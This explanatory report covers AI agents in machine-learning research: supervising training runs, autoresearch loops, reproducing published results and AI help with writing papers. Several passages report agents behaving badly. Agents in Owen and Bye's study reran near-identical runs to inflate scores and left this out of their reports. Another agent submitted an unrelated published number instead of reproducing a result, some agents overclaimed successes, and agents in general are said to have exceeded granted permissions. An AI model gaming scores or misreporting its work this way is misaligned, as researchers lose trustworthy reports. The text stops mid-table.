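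These signs overlap, so the agent may need to run a small experiment. It can go back to the last checkpoint and replay the same batches on another machine. If the jump disappears, the first machine is the most likely cause. If it returns, the agent replays the stretch again without the suspicious batches. If that removes the jump, the cause is probably the data rather than the settings or the code. The test isn't perfect, because tiny rounding differences between machines can decide whether a barely stable run diverges.

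It would be a mistake for an agent to restart a training run every time the loss jumps. PyTorch's developers tested their recovery software by training a model through 1,200 failures. The loss curve shows many small spikes, but each came from a recovering machine and affected the measurements rather than the model.

Other faults hardly show in the loss. In the SmolLM3 run, one problem first appeared as a drop in training speed. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team moved the data to drives inside the machines and reserved a spare machine, which cut the time lost to a failure from 1.5 hours to zero, but the speed kept dropping. The remaining cause was the data loader, which built an index that grew with every step, and replacing the loader fixed the slowdown. An agent that stopped investigating after the first plausible fix would have missed the data loader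 problem.

A worse fault in the same run was that the team had split the model across GPUs and given every GPU the same random seed, when each needed its own. Nobody found the mistake until the model had trained on a trillion tokens and was performing worse than expected, and the team had to start again. To catch such an error sooner, an agent has to evaluate checkpoints during the run and compare them with those of an earlier model.

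### One incident from alert to decision

In this invented example, run 13 of the learning-rate sweep starts at 23:00. It is the first run to combine the new schedule with the highest peak rate. At 00:55, after about 6,200 of its 20,000 updates, the loss climbs from 3.4 to 6.1 and stays there, and an alert activates the agent.

The agent reads the log, which has no error message. The speed is normal, but the gradient is ten times its usual length. The agent then looks at run 1, which used the old schedule with the same peak rate and seed, so it saw the same batches. Run 1's loss didn't jump. That makes a data fault unlikely, though a batch might still cause a jump under one schedule and not the other.

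Next, the agent replays 250 updates from the update 6,000 checkpoint on a spare GPU. This takes under five minutes, and the loss climbs again at the same point, so the original machine is probably fine. Comparing the two schedules shows that the new one has kept the learning rate higher at this stage. The most likely explanation is that the peak rate is too high for the new schedule.

The agent should mark the run as diverged, keep its log, and give the GPU to the next run in the queue. It should leave the other two seeds running, since one diverged run doesn't show that the rate always fails. Lowering the learning rate and continuing might be right in a long run meant to produce a finished model, but here it would spoil the comparison, because the sweep is meant to find which peak rates each schedule can tolerate.

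### Attention saved and calendar time saved

Stopping run 13 frees a GPU about four hours early, but the sweep still finishes at 11:00. The next run starts on that GPU at about 01:00, but the other seven GPUs are busy until 05:00 and then have six hours of work left.

An agent saves calendar time mainly when work would otherwise wait for a person. Suppose run 13 of a sweep crashes at 23:30 with an error that a plain restart doesn't fix. If a researcher finds the crash at 9:00 and relaunches the run at once, the result arrives at 15:00. If an agent repairs and restarts the run at midnight, the whole sweep ends at noon.

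| | Without an agent | With an agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 180 minutes (launching, evening checks, morning diagnosis, collecting results) | 45 minutes (approving the plan, reading the report, checking the charts) | 4 |
| Time from launch to last result | 22 hours | 19 hours | 1.2 |

The working times are guesses, but the two ratios would usually be far apart. If the run didn't crash, the second ratio would be 1. The researcher can use the saved attention to start more experiments, but only if GPUs are available. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

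Meta's agent appears to save a lot of labour. Three engineers using it proposed improvements to eight models, work that had previously taken two engineers per model, so each engineer covered about five times as many models. The figure comes from early adopters at the company that built the agent. Monitoring accounts for only part of the gain, because the agent also suggested ideas and debugged code.

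A public experiment better shows how little attention a very large number of runs can need. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, its schedule and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and people intervened around 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. If each intervention took ten minutes, that would be about 17 hours of human time. The runs used about 14,000 GPU hours, or 19 months on a single GPU.

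### Karpathy's autoresearch

An agent that can launch runs and read their results can also choose the next run. The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released in March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes its three parts: one file the agent may edit, one score to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

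The file contains the code that defines and trains a small language model, and the whole project is 630 lines long. The agent reads the file, makes a change, and trains the model for five minutes. If the score on unseen text improves, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from there. If not, it restores the previous version. The agent has written instructions on what it may not change and when to stop.

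The score is bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text, and lower is better:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A model can lower its loss per token by cutting text into shorter tokens, which are easier to predict. Measuring loss per byte makes models with different vocabularies comparable, as the website Garry's List explains. For example, a model with a loss of 3.2 per token and an average of 4.7 bytes per token scores 3.2 ÷ (0.693 × 4.7), or about 0.98 bits per byte.

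The fixed time limit makes the comparison fair in another way, because a change that improves learning but slows every step has to improve it enough to make up for the lost time. However, a learning-rate schedule that beats the others after five minutes may do worse than them after a week, and the loop can't detect this.

In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the larger one had 24 layers. It also reports that the time to train the larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an 11% saving on a project Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

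The gain held at a somewhat larger scale, which is good evidence that the set of changes wasn't just luck. It doesn't show that each of the 20 changes helped, and both models are tiny by current standards. Karpathy expects leading companies to do the same, testing ideas on small models and moving the best to larger ones, though he says it is "a lot more complex at scale".

Other people have reported similar gains. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data. It ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes agents that propose and run experiments on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers.

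### Is it better than ordinary hyperparameter search?

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Programs have searched for good ones automatically for years, without language models. Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch rediscovered this work. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments in the same way or look things up. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed design offers little beyond the older methods.

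*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time, with five minutes per run, and the researchers repeated the search with three seeds. Most methods chose values for 14 hyperparameters, while one kind of agent could edit the code freely.

Two classical methods, TPE and CMA-ES, did particularly well. TPE divides past runs into good and bad ones and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES samples settings from a distribution of promising values, then moves and reshapes the distribution based on the results. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which a language model receives the centre, size and shape of the CMA-ES distribution on 30% of runs and can propose different settings.

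| Method | Bits per byte (average of three searches) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 values, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

All methods started from about 0.991. The agent that chose the 14 values did worse than random search. It settled early on a narrow range of settings that rarely crashed but barely improved on the starting point. Two other methods based on language models ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of runs, about as often as random search, even though they were given every earlier failure.

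Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the best model they tested fell short of TPE when it edited code. But the gap is only 0.0002, and each method's results varied by about ten times as much between searches, so three searches can't show which is better. Centaur's advantage over TPE is larger, but also rests on three searches each. The comparison excluded the language models' response time, which favours the agents. On the other hand, people had to set sensible ranges for the 14 values, and newer models may search better than Opus 4.6.

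For the four peak rates in the learning-rate project, then, a simple script can choose the runs and an agent can look after them. An agent's own choices are more useful when the options are hard to list in advance, such as ways to rewrite part of the training code. But Prime Intellect's agents, though good at tuning and combining known methods, failed to improve on the baseline when they had to propose new ones.

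### Wasted runs and lucky scores

Experiments use a lot of compute even when people choose them carefully. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's playbook, reports that test runs and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 GPU hours, more than half as many as the final run. An agent that launches runs freely can quickly increase compute use.

Prime Intellect's two agents wasted time in different ways. Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours during its first session because it repeatedly stopped to wait for directions, despite instructions to continue. Codex hardly ever stopped but sometimes adjusted the same few settings for hours. Both agents also tended to add components without testing whether the old ones still helped. In one session, removing harmful components and retuning some settings lowered the record by about 20 steps, a third of the final lead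 over the best human result (2,930 steps against 2,990).

Codex occasionally stopped a run before the learning rate had finished falling. This would be a serious error in the learning-rate project, because much of the improvement can come in that last phase. The agents also tested new optimizers without first finding a suitable learning rate for each, so they may have rejected some good ones.

A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some lucky results. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 1% chance of looking like an improvement by chance, it will keep about seven. Running the same experiment repeatedly makes the problem worse. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to improve a training method. Both repeated nearly identical runs, and the records show they recognised this would inflate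 their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report omitted its own reruns.

The contest that Prime Intellect's agents entered guards against this by requiring a result to pass a statistical test. In the learning-rate project, the researcher could choose the best peak rate from the sweep, retrain that version and the best baseline with new seeds, and compare only the new scores. The extra runs would take very little of the researcher's attention.

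Summaries written by an agent can also leave out results. Prime Intellect used a separate agent to report progress, and it gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. The agent had ignored the better run because Codex hadn't yet committed it to the repository. Nobody had told the agent to count only committed runs, and it didn't apply that rule to Claude. A researcher who relies on such a report might stop the more promising search.

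### Access and approval

To launch and monitor training runs, an agent needs permission to start and stop jobs, read logs, write to shared storage and often change code. An agent that misuses these permissions by mistake can delete checkpoints, stop a colleague's run or spend a month's computing budget in a night. Agents have also exceeded the permissions they were given, so teams restrict what an agent can access as well as telling it what to do.

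Meta's agent works only on the code for the company's ad-ranking models, and engineers go through a checklist before granting it access. The agent estimates the GPU cost of a plan and asks an engineer to approve it. Within the approved budget, it can drop runs that run out of memory or diverge, and it follows a written guide to common failures. It pauses or stops runs when they reach the agreed limits.

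Zimmer and colleagues run their agent inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, and the researcher approves the research plan before the agent starts. In the learning-rate project, the agent could restart a crashed run on its own, but should ask before it requests more GPUs, deletes checkpoints or changes code that all 24 runs share. Changing that code halfway through the sweep could make the finished runs useless for comparison, even if the change fixes a bug.

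## Can agents reproduce published machine learning results?

Agents can usually rerun a paper's experiments when its code is known to work. They fail much more often with the code that authors ordinarily release, and they fail most of the time when they have to rebuild a method from the paper alone. The best timing data are for rerunning code, which took people about half as long when they worked with an agent.

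### Why researchers reproduce papers

The researcher in the learning-rate project needs a strong baseline. If another group has published a schedule that beats the usual one, reviewers will expect a comparison with it. The loss that group reported came from a different model and different data, so the researcher can't copy it and has to get the published method running.

The easiest way to reproduce a published result is to run the authors' code, starting with an experiment from the paper. If the code doesn't reach the published result, the installation may be faulty, and a broken baseline would make a new schedule compared against it look better than it is.

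Researchers have to rebuild a method from the paper when its code hasn't been released. They also do this when the code needs a framework they don't use, or when they want an independent check on the code.

The hardest job is testing whether a claim holds in a new setting, such as a larger model. A group might do this before spending months building on someone else's finding. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes an annual event where researchers examine whether published results can be reproduced and whether they generalise.

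### Running the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no ready-made environment or run script. It has to get the code working and answer questions about the results, such as how accurate a model is. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, which allows for variation between runs.

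The first agent scored 60% at the easiest level. At the hardest level, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then identified errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers an agent could read in leftover project files. On the corrected set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and the next four agents scored 97%.

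Better models explain only part of this rise, because the agent program a model runs in also affects its score. GPT-5 scored 85% on the corrected tasks when it ran in OpenAI's Codex instead of the benchmark's own agent program. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 51% in the benchmark's program and 95% in Codex on the same tasks.

One task shows how the program that runs a model can affect whether it reproduces a result. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran a PyTorch script that crashed because a folder path was too long for the data loader. The model found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. In the benchmark's program, the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, the model searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

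Agents do better when they repair a paper's original code than when they replace it. Nadgir and colleagues found that targeted fixes succeeded 95% of the time and complete rewrites 68%. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that rewrites don't do worse merely because agents use them on harder tasks.

CORE-Bench makes reproduction look easier than it is because its papers come from Code Ocean, a site that hosts runnable research code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a selection bias towards projects that already work.

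*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with whatever their authors had released. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one result that supports the main claim, such as 79.42% accuracy, within a tolerance, on a set of satellite images. A separate model checked the logs and outputs rather than relying on the agent's report.

| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Success rate of the best agent |
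|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | Write the method, train and test | 15% |

These agents ran on four cheaper models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest current agents would probably do better. Some of the failures may be due to problems in the papers, since nobody had confirmed that a person could reproduce all 100 results.

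Reproducing every claim in a paper is harder still. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes reruns of the papers that ICML, another leading conference, selected for talks in 2026. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed 105 reruns, and only eight reproduced more than 80% of the paper's claims. Common problems included missing files, broken dependencies and code whose results didn't match the paper. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

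### Rebuilding a method from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without looking at the authors' code. The agent submits its own code with a script that should produce all the results. The testers run the script on a clean machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent wrote into its files.

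Few attempts succeed completely, so PaperBench gives credit for partial work. Each paper has a tree of requirements that one of its authors helped write. The main branches might be the paper's experiments, and each divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total, and the agent passes or fails each one. They cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper.

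A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. In an invented example for a paper on a learning-rate schedule, the main comparison has a weight of 3 and the ablation a weight of 1.

| Branch | Requirement | Weight in branch | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The code implements both schedules | 1 | Yes |
| Main comparison | All training runs finish | 1 | Yes |
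| Main comparison | The new schedule gives the reported improvement | 2 | No |
| Ablation without warm-up | The code can turn off the warm-up | 1 | Yes |
| Ablation without warm-up | The runs without warm-up finish | 1 | No |
| Ablation without warm-up | The loss rises as reported | 2 | No |

The main comparison scores (1 + 1)/4 = 50%, and the ablation scores 1/4 = 25%. The whole attempt scores

(3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) ÷ 4 ≈ 44%

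even though the agent reproduced neither result. A cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code requirements and never runs the code, so it would give this attempt 100%. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43% on Code-Dev, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

In the first full tests, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also asked people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs to rebuild papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Three papers are too few to show how well people do in general, and counting only the best attempt raises the human score.

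By April 2026, the best agent tested in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged 33.7% across all 20 papers. This was the team's own system, AiScientist, running on the open model GLM-5. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%. AiScientist's scores for individual papers ranged from 8% to 61%, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do on any particular paper. The rise since 2025 is less certain because Chen and colleagues used a newer model as the grader. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

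### What improved the results

In AiScientist, one agent coordinates specialist agents that read the paper, order the tasks, write code and run experiments. The specialists record their plans, results and failed attempts in shared project files, so an agent that starts ten hours into a project can read what earlier agents assumed and tried instead of relying on a short summary. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, its score fell by 6.4 points.

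Working longer did not by itself improve results. With GLM-5, a simple agent scored 22.6% and cost $4.90 per paper, while a version that ran for more rounds scored 22.4% and cost $54.90. AiScientist cost $12.20 per paper.

AiScientist's more successful attempts spent a larger share of their steps on checking and a smaller share on experiments. Checking may not have caused the success, because an easier paper leaves more time for checking. But Salunkhe and colleagues similarly found that when successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked it against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it.

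### What stops agents

Papers leave out details that their authors know from experience or consider obvious. A paper may say that the learning rate "decays to zero" without saying whether it reaches zero at the last update or earlier. PaperBench fills many such gaps with notes from the original authors, so its scores may overstate what an agent can do with an ordinary paper.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) tests ways of recovering this unwritten knowledge. It measures the gap between the official code's result and the agent's as a percentage of the larger result. For example, if the official code reaches 80% accuracy and the agent's version reaches 72%, the gap is 10%. Without official code, a researcher rebuilding a method can't calculate this gap directly and can compare results only with the numbers in the paper.

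Many agents write plausible code and then fail to test it properly. In PaperBench's first tests, the agents' final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours. That is enough for some small experiments, but very short for those in the benchmark's 20 research papers. The most common mistake in RECLAIM, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those 63 attempts, 38 were on the 33 papers without code. Ten attempts on those 33 papers never launched an experiment.

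Agents also stop early. Failed attempts in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of their GPU budget. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) notes that two of PaperBench's original agents improved little after the first hour, so it limits them to one hour in its own tests.

Computing power rarely limited agents in RECLAIM, but the budgets were generous and the benchmark excluded any experiment that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful NVIDIA GPU. Salunkhe and colleagues also chose the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's claim. Complete reruns can cost far more. Huxiu reports that SAI estimated a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's prices, with 17 papers above $100,000 and one near $2.2 million. An agent can save a researcher the work of setting up such a rerun, but few groups could pay to run it.

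### Does a high score mean time saved?

Nadgir and colleagues tested agents and also timed people. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result per paper from papers in machine learning and social science. The researchers randomly assigned each person five papers to do by hand and five to do with Codex running GPT-5.4. Across 20 papers and 50 sessions, working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with Codex.

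The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The study also measured the length of the session rather than the person's working time. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person only had to start the agent. If a session takes two hours by hand and 57 minutes with an agent, but the person works for only 15 of those minutes, the speed-up by this report's definition would be 8.

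The time saving might also be smaller elsewhere, because the participants were authors of the paper and each experiment had to need less than 45 minutes of computing. Nadgir and colleagues did not measure whether the final answers were correct, so extra checking could use up some of the time saved. People who leave everything to the agent also learn less about the code, which matters if they then need to change it.

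No comparable measurement exists for rebuilding a method without code. Starace and colleagues say that an expert needs at least several days to rebuild one of the papers they tested agents on. An agent's 34% score doesn't mean it has done a third of that work, because the score weights each requirement by its importance rather than the time it takes, and the missing part may be the most difficult.

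Under the simple model used earlier for OpenAI's success rates, an agent with a 15% success rate saves time on a 40-hour rebuild only if instructing it and checking its work take less than six hours. Experts needed tens of hours to fully grade a single PaperBench attempt, but a researcher who needs one baseline has much less to check. Even a failed attempt may leave useful code. The best RECLAIM agents got at least partway to the result on about two thirds of the papers that came with code but no trained model.

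Researchers still have to check an agent's work because its own reports of success are unreliable. Agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes but had only 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed, so it did not claim some results that it had reproduced.

### Is the paper wrong, or the agent?

Suppose a paper reports that its schedule lowers the loss by 0.05, and the agent finds an improvement of only 0.01. The agent may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out a setting. The difference could also be chance, which running more seeds would reveal. Or the authors may have tuned their schedule more carefully than the baseline, in which case the agent's smaller improvement is closer to the true effect.

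People also fail to reproduce published results. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes one researcher's attempts to reproduce 255 papers independently, which succeeded for 162 of them. In RECLAIM, agents ran the right experiment but missed the published number in 76 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say how many of these misses were the agents' fault, because no person had reproduced the same results on the same machines.

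Repeated attempts to reproduce a paper don't always settle whether its results hold. In summer 2026, Hugging Face ran a challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automated judging counted 266 papers as fully reproduced, but independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Some of the claimed refutations were wrong, but others held up, and several authors confirmed the errors and began corrections.

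Agents can find where a paper and its code disagree. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent audit 100 papers, 87 of which had code. It reported 609 discrepancies. Machine learning researchers examined 120 of the reports and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect, though they considered some others trivial. The reports gave precise locations in the paper and the code, which makes them quick to check.

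A paper's conclusion may be true even when a discrepancy is real. SAI found a paper that advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%. That refutes the efficiency claim, but the method might work just as well with fewer trained parameters. Someone has to decide whether to test this, ask the paper's authors or choose another baseline.

When an agent tests a claim in a new setting and gets a different result, the paper and the agent may both be right. For example, a schedule may help a small model but not a large one. In the ICML challenge, some counterexamples appeared only when runs went on longer than the original experiments. Abid says people still need to interpret such long-run behaviour and judge whether the longer test is a fair test of the paper's claim.

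## How much time does AI save in writing papers?

AI saves the most time on writing tasks where the content is already settled, such as language editing, and much less on deciding what the results show. Few studies have timed the separate stages of writing a paper, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of writing and from scientists' own estimates. There is better evidence on how AI has changed the number of papers and the work of judging them.

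### Which parts of a paper need decisions

Suppose the learning-rate project's runs have finished and the researcher wants to write up the results. The stages of writing differ in how much of the content is already settled and how much the researcher still has to decide.

| Stage | Mostly settled | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining | The usual order of sections | The main claim and which experiments support it |
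| Drafting | The models, data and settings | What to emphasise, and how the work relates to earlier papers |
| Language editing | Nearly everything | Whether a smoother sentence still means the same |
| Figures and tables | The numbers | Which comparisons to show, and on what scale |
| Formatting | The conference's template | What to cut to fit the page limit |
| Stating what the results show | The measured scores | How strong a claim they justify, and for which models |

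An agent that can read the project's files can draft the paragraph on the experimental setup with little help, because the configuration files list the schedules, peak rates and seeds. But it can't look up in those files whether an improvement on two small models justifies a claim about language models in general.

A quick AI draft can save little time if the researcher hasn't yet decided on the argument. *LogicTree* (2026) reports interviews with six academic writers, five of whom started from fragments such as rough outlines rather than continuous text. Four of the six rarely used AI to organise a complete argument, and one often spent longer reading and understanding the generated text than developing ideas. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

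Writers can also reverse the order. For a blog post about arXiv, Avasthi (2026) gave Claude grievances and ideas to organise, then revised the draft where it was wrong. Checking is easier this way because the writer already knows what the text should say.

### Timed writing tasks

The largest measured savings come from documents whose content is settled in advance. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tested AutoIND, a system that drafts summaries for applications to begin drug trials. It produced two complete first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, each from about 60 source documents. Writing one by hand takes an estimated 100 hours, based on earlier applications, so by that estimate AutoIND was 27 to 38 times as fast. The comparison covers only the first draft. If an AI draft needed 20 more hours of checking and repair than a manual one, AutoIND would be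 a little over 4 times as fast.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) is the best-known controlled experiment on AI and writing. In it, 453 professionals did short writing tasks from their own occupations, and a random half could use ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the average time fell by 40%, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and quality scores rose by 18%.

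These gains may not carry over to research papers. A short professional text can succeed by being clear and plausible, but a results section also has to match the experiments. Explaining months of work to a model also takes longer than pasting in a task description. In MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expects smaller gains in practice even for ordinary writing, because people have to check facts and write prompts. On the other hand, the experiment didn't test today's agents, which can read a project's files and draw its figures.

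*Reactive Writers* (2026), a more recent experiment, found a much smaller saving. The median participant finished a short essay in 213 seconds with AI suggestions and 237 seconds without, a 1.1x speed-up. Participants took about 31% of their text from the AI, but they also spent almost two minutes not writing while suggestions were on the screen. The tool offered suggestions whenever the writer paused, so the result is weak evidence of how much time asking for a whole draft would save.

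*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) gives hours by stage for one long scientific document, a report on climate change that 13 authors wrote with an AI assistant. They logged about 46.5 hours in the tool.

| Stage | Share of logged time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 11% | 5 |
| Report sections | 73% | 34 |
| Final pass | 16% | 7 |

The AI's draft of the sections had 26 references. The sections doubled in length while the authors worked on them, and the final report had 67 references. Most of the human time therefore went into developing text the AI had already drafted. Without a control group, the log can't be used to calculate how many hours the assistant saved. It also excludes work done outside the tool.

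### What scientists report

Writing and communication made up 27% of the average scientist's research messages to AI in the study by Liao and colleagues, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Scientists in the study estimated that work of the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI overall, 2.83 times as long for research software and 1.35 times as long for research management. Those were the highest and lowest estimates among eight activities, so the estimate for writing lies between them.

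Requests for writing led to follow-up questions, checks or revisions 38% of the time, more often than requests for any other activity. The rate for research software was 34%. This doesn't mean that text takes longer to fix than code, because a follow-up may be a ten-second request for a shorter sentence. But the most common difficulty, named by 45% of respondents, was the time needed to check and correct output.

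These estimates probably overstate how much time AI saves. The participants had signed up for a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT, and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville thinks AI enthusiasts are even worse than other people at judging their own productivity (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*).

Another survey suggests a smaller gain over the whole week. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week across all their tasks. In a 40-hour week, they would therefore do work that would take about 47 hours without AI, a speed-up of about 1.2. The two surveys may be compatible if the estimate of 1.9 applies mainly to tasks on which people use AI.

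People also use AI differently at each stage of writing. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a survey of academic writing, 54% asked AI for an outline when planning and 46% used it to reorder their points. When reviewing a text, 75% used it for grammar and spelling, but only 43% used it to find unclear sections. The most popular uses are those where the writer can quickly accept or reject a suggestion.

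### Who gains most from language editing

AI can save more time for researchers who write in a second language, because they have more editing to do. Suppose two researchers each need 48 hours for the rest of a paper, but one needs 12 hours to edit the English and the other needs 3. If AI makes editing four times as fast, the first saves 9 hours and finishes the paper 1.18 times as fast. The second saves a little over 2 hours and finishes 1.05 times as fast.

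Publication records fit this pattern. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked the abstracts of papers posted from 2018 to June 2024 for signs of AI writing. They dated each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper and compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. On arXiv, adoption was associated with 43.0% more papers for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 23.7% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, a social science repository, the figures were 88.9% and 46.2%.

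Names and institutions are a crude guide to someone's first language, but a study with a different approach had a similar result. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found that non-native authors whose vocabulary became more complex also increased their yearly output relative to native speakers. Neither study measured hours. arXiv now requires a full English version of every paper, partly because machine translation has become good enough, Physics Today reports.

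### Does faster writing lead to more papers?

Kusumegi and colleagues found that, across all authors, AI adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv than similar non-adopters. They excluded papers in the core areas of AI so that the field's growth wouldn't distort the result. The figure therefore doesn't cover most machine learning research. It may also overstate the effect of AI, because an author who is already becoming more productive posts more papers, and each one is another chance for the detector to flag the author as an adopter.

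Surveys find a similar correlation. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that social scientists who use coding agents post more working papers than those who don't.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents received two months of free access to Claude Code. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

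The trial doesn't rule out that AI speeds up writing, because both groups could use chatbots to edit prose, and many in the control group also used AI for research tasks. For example, 34% of the people with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. Six months is also short for a social science paper. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that AI caused the higher output of people who chose to use it.

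### Polished prose as a weaker sign of good work

Before language models, a well-written paper was some evidence of careful research, because both took effort. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They measured the complexity of abstracts with the Flesch reading ease score:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

A lower score means more complex text. Sentences of 20 words with 1.6 syllables per word score about 51, while sentences of 25 words with 1.9 syllables per word score about 21.

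More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance for papers with such signs. The same reversal appeared in the review scores of all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

One explanation is that AI makes it easy to write impressive prose for a weak paper. Another is that reviewers recognise AI prose and mark the paper down even when the research is sound. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, because both measures of quality depend on reviewers. In either case, reviewers can no longer treat elaborate prose as a sign of quality and have to examine the experiments, which takes longer.

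Disclosing AI use would help reviewers. Most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few disclose it, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann told *Nature*, according to 许. In a 2025 survey cited by Aiken (2026), 58% of researchers used AI tools, but only 22% of American respondents thought the tools would make their work better.

### Checking passes to moderators and reviewers

Saving authors time can create work for other people. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which relies on volunteers.

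| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
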